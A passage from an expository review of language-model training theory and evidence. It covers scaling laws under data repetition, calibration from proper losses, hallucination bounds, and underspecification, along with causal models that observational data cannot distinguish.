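Newer experiments suggest that the formula is wrong to simply add its terms, which implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens, tuning the training separately for each combination. Extra data lowered the loss more for larger networks. They proposed a formula in which the two terms interact, fitted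 it to the three smaller datasets, and used it to predict the losses on the largest. Its typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the additive formula. *Skaling* (2026) also reports lower errors for an interacting formula in most of its tests. If this pattern continues, the additive formula underestimates how much a shortage of data raises the loss of a very large network.

### Overfitting and the two optima

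The calculation above assumes a single pass through the data. A developer with spare compute can also train on the same text many times, but at some point the model overfits, meaning that further training lowers the loss on the training data but raises it on new data.

This is consistent with log loss having a unique optimum, because the expected loss and the training loss each have their own. The expected loss is lowest at the true distribution, and the training loss is lowest at the distribution of the examples in the dataset. The same proof of uniqueness applies to both, with observed frequencies replacing true probabilities in the training loss.

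In text, the two optima are far apart because most long passages occur only once. Suppose the dataset contains the words "the last ferry leaves at" once, followed by "nine", while in text generally the next word is "nine" 30% of the time and "ten" 70% of the time. The training loss on this passage is lowest when the model gives "nine" a probability of 1. As the model raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.99, its training loss falls from 1.20 to 0.01 nats, but its expected loss rises from 0.61 to 3.23 nats. For passages that don't occur in the dataset, the training optimum is undefined, so the prediction depends on the network's structure and on how training proceeded.

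A model can get closer to the truth during training and then move away from it. In the coin example, a prediction that starts at 0.5 and moves steadily towards the training optimum of 0.7 passes through the true value, 0.6. Stopping there would give a lower expected loss than continuing to 0.7. The optimisation error in Bottou and Bousquet's split can therefore be negative, in which case using more compute to remove it makes the model worse.

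### Repeating the data

Repetition matters because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of training on text, grows fourfold a year.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of repeated training data, and its results were encouraging. It covered more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, varying the amount of distinct text and the number of passes through it, or epochs. The largest model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. The returns from repetition faded after about 16 epochs.

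They described this by replacing D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches 16U and stops there. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the same formula, notes that even infinite compute adds no effective data beyond this limit. As a rough illustration, putting sixteen times the data into the refitted Chinchilla formula would cut the remainder at 1.4 trillion tokens from 0.075 to 0.027 nats.

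In this formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues did see repetition raise the loss, and their formula badly underestimated the final loss of some models, including one trained for 44 epochs. They left this effect out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of the data, could prevent it.

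Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, included the harm. They trained hundreds of models on between 50 million and 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, and the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the network, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. In the most flexible version of the law, each additional repetition adds more to the penalty than the one before.

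They tested the law by using different formulas to choose networks for the same data and compute, then training those networks. The results for 500 million distinct tokens appear below. Compute is in floating-point operations. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so lower is better.

| Compute | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
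| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

If a developer had followed the Chinchilla formula and treated repeated text as new, doubling the compute would have produced a worse model. The same extra compute lowered the loss when it went into training a larger network for fewer epochs. Whether more compute helps or hurts on the same data therefore depends on how the developer uses it.

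Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many times training text can be repeated before repetition does harm. They compared each repeated run with runs of the same network on fresh text, and found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. With half a billion distinct tokens, their fitted formula put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range of sizes they tested, using more compute beyond that point raised the loss, however it was used.

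This seems to conflict with the success of the 2.2-billion-parameter network above. Chai and Xiong suggest that further gains would come from networks larger than those in their main experiment, trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, as Lovelace and colleagues recommend.

The effect of repetition on the loss also depends on the kind of text and the order in which it is repeated. In a small network trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, the loss on computer code rose well above its minimum, while the loss on books didn't rise. Repeating each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the network saw each token just as often. A formula based only on network size, the amount of data and the number of epochs can't predict these differences.

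All of Chai and Xiong's runs omitted weight decay, the most common form of regularisation in language models. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the usual strength cut the loss they attributed to overfitting by about 70%. The point at which more compute becomes harmful therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

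### How much more the same data can yield

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if compute is unlimited and the data are fixed. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay, the loss of a 300-million-parameter network eventually rose as they added epochs. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. One with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each.

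They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the standard value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the network grew. The four sizes they trained fitted the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. An unlimited network would thus reach a loss of 3.43. Muennighoff and colleagues had been right that regularisation could prevent the harm, at least for added parameters.

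Training several networks and averaging their predictions did better still. Each network started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a single network tends to learn just one of several useful features, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. This resembles the averaging in the posterior predictive, except that every network gets equal weight.

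| Training method, all on the same 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited network | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks | 3.34, or 3.27 with settings tuned for ensembles |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited networks | 3.17 |

The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. The limits are extrapolations, and the last is extrapolated from other extrapolations. But the evidence for the gain doesn't depend entirely on them, since an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter networks gave a gain equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

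The first and last rows use the same text, so the whole difference of 0.58 nats between them comes from the method. The standard method had left information in the data unused. A further experiment supports this. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter network generate text, then trained a new network of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text. The generated text contained no new observations of the world, yet the second network was much better than the first and roughly matched the 3.43 limit. This gives some experimental support to Bengio and colleagues' claim that compute can improve a predictor without new data, even for networks that train on ordinary text rather than on simulations from a world model.

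Work in 2026 has added smaller gains. Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with a second training loss, which had the network predict the next token with random parts of the preceding text hidden. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter network from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, on datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, using the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

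Xu and colleagues also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary models learn to predict the next word. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models do better when data are scarce. Xu and colleagues got the same result at 257 million parameters with standard weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about equal. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from too little regularisation in the ordinary model.

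### What remains at the limit

The loss that the data themselves make unavoidable is much harder to estimate. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated the floor, meaning the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Their three main methods gave floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. On that estimate, even the best method in the table is about 1.2 nats above the floor because it has only 200 million tokens. But the floor in Xu and colleagues' formula is 0.306 nats. The two teams' losses aren't directly comparable, yet it's hard to believe that the entropy of web text is six times higher in one experiment than in the other. Experiments on small datasets are evidently a poor guide to the floor.

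They also leave open whether an even better method could get below 3.17 on the same text. Each limit in the table depends on the training method as well as the data. The 2026 experiments on repeated data described here used networks of at most 2.2 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gains would be as large in a leading company's models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the advantage in data might persist, because the loss fell at a similar rate for all three methods as they added text.

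How fast compute closes the removable part of the gap is just as uncertain. For a query with a weight of 1 in 100, Pinsker's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if the average divergence is below 0.0002 nats. If the approximation error shrank as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, reaching that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ parameters, some 30 million times as many as Chinchilla had. If it shrank as in Kim and colleagues' curve, about 220 billion parameters would be enough. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the networks used to fit the curves. They are also estimates of the size needed to get close to what an unlimited network would predict after the same kind of training, which need not be the Bayesian posterior.

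## Does a lower loss bring truthful and calibrated answers?

The losses in the scaling experiments measure how well a model predicts text. People who ask a model a question usually want a true answer, or a reliable probability if the answer is uncertain. Training on log loss makes the probabilities much more reliable, but it does less to make the answers true, because the people who wrote most of the training text were sometimes wrong.

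### Why low log loss favours calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its answers on a large group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Changing every 70% to 60% would cut its log loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. This change requires no knowledge about any particular question, so a model trained to a low loss should have few such easy improvements left.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument exact for yes-or-no predictions. It considers adjustments that replace a predicted probability with another, based only on the original probability. Under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. For example, if events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, changing those predictions to 60% lowers the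 expected loss, whereas no adjustment would lower it if they happened 70% of the time.

They also proved a version for predictors that are only nearly calibrated. It allows only smooth adjustments, which a few extra network layers could carry out. If the best such adjustment would save G nats, then

calibration error ≤ √(G/2).

The calibration error here measures the gap between predictions and outcomes, with smoothing that treats nearby probabilities alike. If no smooth adjustment to the predictions could lower the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01.

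This condition is much weaker than reaching the global minimum of the loss. Adjusting a model's predictions can't add knowledge, so a model can become calibrated long before its predictions are close to the truth.

However, a model with the lowest loss in a restricted family can still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and an equally common class is spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, the true probability of either class is exactly 50%, but the best-fitting curve rises through that region and gives a different probability almost everywhere. Predicting 50% for every point would be perfectly calibrated, yet the curve has a lower loss. Logistic regression can't represent the adjustment that would correct the curve, but a deep network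 usually can.

The loss also has to be low on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers had poor calibration because they fitted small datasets almost perfectly but did not reach a low loss on new data. Regularisation can also help. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a calibration guarantee for training with an L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay.

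### Calibration in language models

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining. Developers usually then post-train it, often with rewards, to turn it into an assistant. Base models tend to be well calibrated about the next token, but the probability of a token isn't the probability of an answer, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

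Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration by the meaning of models' answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

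On open questions, small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. For open questions, extra scale seems to improve the answers without improving the match between confidence and accuracy, which is already good in small models.

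The models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, as Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted. To become less confident in an answer, a model has to lower the probability of every wording of it, starting with the first word. This requires predicting, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach that answer, and on a hard problem it can't predict that until it has done the reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of their samples gave it, so the models were underconfident. Using more computation to answer a question can therefore make a model more accurate but less calibrated.

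Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison tested Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, after two kinds of post-training. The model was fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers, which uses log loss. It became significantly miscalibrated after further training with direct preference optimisation, which favours the answers that people preferred and isn't a proper loss. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from such training, but it doesn't imply that the training will cause miscalibration.

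Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy, and that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. These models still keep some information about their uncertainty. Research cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence they express in words is better calibrated than their underlying probabilities.

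### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They prove that a calibrated base model must make some errors of this kind even if its training text contains no errors.

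The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A judge then faces a mixture: half the statements come from the training distribution p, which contains only valid ones, and half are random picks from E. A language model can act as the judge if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is

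err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_judge is the share of the mixture that the model misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that p gives them.

The inequality follows from looking at each way to misjudge a statement:

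- If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will generate it at least that often.
- If the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and δ is zero, it must place 30% of its own probability on statements it rejects. Each of these gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can absorb no more than |V|/|E| in total. The rest of the 30% falls on errors.

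Log loss keeps δ small. If the model multiplied the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor and rescaled the total to 1, the loss would initially change at a rate equal to δ, so unless δ is zero, a factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss.

The inequality matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to recognise a misspelling, but nothing in the training text helps it judge whether a date is the birthday of someone the text never mentions. It can do little better than chance, so err_judge is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model gives a date for such people, its error rate is therefore close to 100%.

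### How often must it err?

The answer depends on how many such facts will come up. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data alone. The chance that the next item is new is about equal to the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. This holds because every item in a random sequence is equally likely to have come last, and the last item is new exactly when it appears only once.

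Kalai and colleagues apply this to random facts such as birthdays. Let s be the share of N training statements that concern a person whose birthday appears only once. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

This extends an earlier bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

Suppose that s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a billion statements, the two correction terms are each about 0.5 percentage points, so the model must err at least 18.9% of the time. With 10 million statements, the minimum is 15.3%. With 10,000, the correction terms exceed 20%, so the bound is below zero and rules out no error rate. The paper also describes an efficient calibrated method that would err at most 20.0% of the time with a billion statements, so the bound is nearly exact in this setting.

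The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the length of training, so more compute can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training text. Adding more text can, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would generate no falsehoods.

The model doesn't learn to answer "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday, because log loss penalises that answer when the text being predicted gives a date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss is log 365, or 5.9 nats. If it moves 99% of that probability to "I don't know", each date is left with 0.01/365 and the loss rises to 10.5 nats. A simple program that looks up known birthdays and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would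 predict ordinary text badly.

Here the model correctly gives each date a probability of 1/365. The falsehood appears when software draws one date at random and presents it as an answer. A system that reported the probability of a given statement, as the proposed Scientist AI would, could correctly answer 1/365 for each date.

### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and controlled how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows for this smaller rise in false outputs because miscalibration also rose.

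They also miscalibrated models on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. The models became overconfident about the repeated examples, so they generated those examples more often and guessed less. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without changing accuracy. A model that is worse at predicting text can therefore make fewer false statements.

The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds to the theorem's setup plausible conjectures that the data support but don't confirm. If such conjectures have a 20% chance of being true, a model that generates them will make, on average, one discovery for every four falsehoods, and suppressing everything the training data don't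 confirm would remove both. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more one-off facts made more discoveries.

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. Some instructions offered 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer to models that abstained, which creates the same incentive as deducting three or nine points, respectively, for a wrong answer. With either of these instructions, all four models guessed so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

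### Learning human falsehoods

The hallucination theorem assumes error-free text. Real text also contains popular mistakes, which a model can learn because they appear often. Suppose that 60% of the passages answering a medical question give a popular but false answer, and 40% give the true one. Log loss is lowest only when the model gives the false answer a probability of 60%, for an expected loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99% would have an expected loss of 2.77 nats. As training approaches the optimum, it moves the model away from the truth on this question, even though the optimal model is perfectly calibrated about what people write.

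Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models answer truthfully using *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A smaller model may have scored higher because it had not learned the misconceptions or because it gave vague or irrelevant answers, which counted as truthful. They also chose many of the questions because the largest version of GPT-3 got them wrong, which made that model look worse.

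The trend didn't last. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions about common misconceptions, but that post-training produced a large improvement. It also found that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, making the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

Calibration results for base models don't contradict this, because calibration is measured as an average over a set of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia in general and still be overconfident on questions chosen for their misleading answers. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a case outside their theory.

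The Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) described 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model had to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. But when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested larger models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered. A decline over one range of model sizes is therefore weak evidence that still larger models will do worse.

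### Recording who said what

LawZero uses the contextualization step to deal with false statements in human writing, recording most text in the form "source S asserted X". According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results enter the dataset as facts. For everything else, the system treats the truth of X as a separate unknown and assigns it a probability based on what would best explain all the records.

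For example, suppose X starts at even odds, three websites assert X, and a clinical trial gives a result 20 times more probable if X is false. If the websites would repeat the claim whether or not it is true, their assertions carry no information, and the posterior probability of X is 1/21, or about 5%. But if the system treats them as independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, each assertion multiplies the odds by four. The odds become 64/20, and the probability of X rises to 76%. The data has the same format in both cases, so the benefit depends on how well the system models why people say things.

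The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out several conditions for a lower loss to bring truthful and calibrated answers. The conversion of raw text must label claims correctly, though the paper specifies only what the conversion must achieve and doesn't provide an algorithm for it. The data must not have been selected to mislead. Whenever a source asserts X, training must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion, so that the system has to estimate how likely X is to be true.

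Truthful answers also require an unknown labelled "X is true" to represent whether X is true. In subjects where the data contain only assertions, the system never observes this, so the unknown could come to stand for something else that explains the assertions, such as "most people accept X". Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will settle on facts because one fact can explain many separate records compactly, and that the distinction between fact and assertion will carry over from subjects with direct measurements to those without. They call these premises that need empirical support. More compute would help the system find the best explanation of the records, even if that explanation is popular opinion.

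### The single most likely output

A model's most probable output can be poor even when its distribution is accurate. Machine translation systems usually search for a high-probability translation by keeping only a few candidates at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation. For more than half the sentences in an English-German test set, that translation was empty. The usual search had given sensible translations because it failed to find the most probable ones.

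An empty translation can be the most probable output even when the distribution is perfect, although Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, which share the probability between them. Suppose the most probable of these has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If one in every thousand translations in the data is missing, the correct probability of an empty translation is 0.001, which is higher. Drawing translations at random would give an empty one only about once in a thousand tries, whereas exact search would return it every time. Using more compute for search can therefore make the output worse even when the distribution is good.

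### Does loss predict performance on tasks?

Loss is a good predictor of a model's average performance across many tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks. They measured how compactly each model could encode new text, which is equivalent to its log loss. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 between the two.

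Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance improved predictably with falling loss on only 39% of tasks. On the others, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no clear trend. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could also change the pattern.

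This is partly because the loss averages over every token, while success on a task may depend on a few. In a 500-token solution whose correctness depends on one digit, raising the probability of the right digit from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.004 nats. Small gains per step can also multiply. A model that gets each step of a 50-step calculation right 90% of the time completes the calculation correctly 0.5% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time.

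## Do models with equal loss behave alike on unfamiliar inputs?

Log loss determines a model's best predictions only on inputs that can occur in the data. On any other input, two models can disagree completely while both have the lowest possible loss.

Suppose the training strings are "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb", all equally common, and two programs predict them letter by letter. Both give the correct probabilities for when the b's begin. After that, the first program adds b's until there are as many as all the a's so far, and the second adds b's until there are as many as the a's at the start of the string. Their predictions match throughout every training string, and both have the minimum expected loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats per string, so more training on the same strings would not favour either. But after "abaa", which never occurs in training, the first program adds "bb" and the second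 stops at once.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings of this kind, then tested it on openings that break the pattern. It completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's, whereas an untrained network never did. They also trained two more networks with an extra loss on such openings, one using helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three trained networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but their success on the pattern-breaking openings varied widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

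### Same test score, different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues documented this problem across many practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on new data similar to the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic forecast. At first, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow by 10% a day, β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits as well as β = 0.6 with D = 2. But under the standard equations, 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In their simulations,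 the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search for the best fit began.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The researchers also tested a larger classifier, BiT, which had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images.

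*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern in models that transcribe speech. The models were trained on audiobook recordings and tested on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings.

| Models | Measure of variation between runs | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 classifiers | standard deviation of accuracy | 0.11 points | 2.4 points (pixelated), 0.8 (altered contrast) |
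| 30 BiT classifiers | standard deviation of accuracy | 0.09 points | 0.8 points (pixelated), 1.9 (altered contrast) |
| 6 speech models, 2 billion parameters | range of word error rate | 0.04 points | 8.57 points |
| 3 speech models, 8 billion parameters | range of word error rate | 0.06 points | 2.66 points |

The larger image classifiers were 55.5% accurate on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the smaller ones. But the variation between copies shrank on one kind of altered image and grew on the other, so scale improved average accuracy without making the copies consistently more alike.

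All the speech models of a given size started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the training data and which connections were randomly switched off at each step. Even so, among the 2-billion-parameter models, the one with the best score on audiobooks had the worst score on Common Voice. Training on more, and more varied, speech weakened the seed's influence on most of the fairness measures that Ginjala and colleagues studied. Using extra compute to make three passes through the same recordings instead of one did not. Across four seeds, the variation in their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, rose by 20%.

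Models with similar calibration on familiar inputs can also differ in calibration on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared two versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The two versions had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type.

These failures differ from cases where the best-scoring predictor is undesirable. One skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks improved its predictions on that data, so a perfect optimiser would also use them. In an underspecified problem, some of the best-scoring predictors may behave as intended, but the training objective does not favour them over the others.

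### Language models with nearly equal loss

Almost any sequence of words could occur in real text, if only rarely. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that if every sequence has a positive probability, the expected log loss has a unique optimum. But they argue that models very close to this optimum can still lack important abilities.

Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a distribution that provably has this ability once the prompt contains enough examples. They then change it on a few long prompts by swapping the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. Suppose such a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, and the two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The swap creates a KL divergence of 1.76 nats on that prompt but adds less than two billionths of a nat to the average. The altered model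 can stay within any positive limit on the average divergence, however small, and still fail on a sufficiently long prompt.

The proof is limited because it uses a different prompt for each level of divergence. For any particular prompt, a low enough loss still guarantees the right answer, as with the rare queries discussed earlier. Reizinger and colleagues also built the altered distribution by hand, and real language models do learn in context, so the proof doesn't show that training tends to produce such failures.

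Even models with the same predictions can respond differently to further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate. This let them train networks to almost the lowest possible loss and then measure how well the networks learned a new task. They found three ways to change the result while the original loss stayed the same:

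- Networks that continued training after the loss had stopped falling did better on the new task.
- Larger networks did better than smaller ones.
- Networks trained with an additional objective, designed to spoil later learning, did worse.

Among networks with equal loss, the best were usually those whose loss changed least when their weights changed slightly. Liu and colleagues note that they could not repeat the comparison on real, large-scale text because training did not get close enough to the minimum.

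A network trained further for a new task reuses its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between them but highly dissimilar representations. This difference matters to a developer who adapts the model to another task. It doesn't make a finished predictor's answers ambiguous, because log loss singles out the best predictions, though different weights can produce them.

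Loss and performance diverge less in tests on real language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, that differed only in weight decay. A lower loss usually went with better performance on later tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse.

The strongest evidence that models with equal loss behave alike comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 6,000 saved versions of language models. Models with similar losses that had learned from the same data also had closely matching losses on nine question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, even when one was a transformer and the other used Mamba, a very different architecture. Changing the training data substantially altered the relationship between the two losses,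 but changing the network's size or the optimiser settings made little difference.

However, failures on rare inputs like the altered prompts would barely change average losses on common tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the models may agree because current architectures have similar inductive biases. If so, the models could also make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

### Causal models that observation cannot tell apart

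A system that checks proposed actions must predict what will happen if someone intervenes. These inputs can be unfamiliar because the system's data may describe only what happens without intervention.

Suppose that a factory's records show a valve closed on half of all days and high pressure on half of all days. On 90% of days, the valve is either closed with high pressure or open with normal pressure. Perhaps closing the valve raises the pressure, or perhaps high pressure triggers a mechanism that closes the valve. Both causal models can fit the records exactly:

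| Probability of high pressure | If closing the valve raises the pressure | If high pressure closes the valve |
|---|---|---|
| On days when the records show the valve closed | 90% | 90% |
| If an operator closes the valve | 90% | 50% |

Under the second model, the operator's action has no effect on the pressure, which is high on half of all days. The two models have the same expected log loss, 1.02 nats per day, and more records of this kind would never distinguish them.

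Bengio gave this problem as a reason for the Bayesian approach in his 2024 proposal. Even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models, and those that imply the same distribution form a Markov equivalence class. In the factory example, maximum likelihood training could select the second model, which would confidently underestimate the danger of closing the valve.

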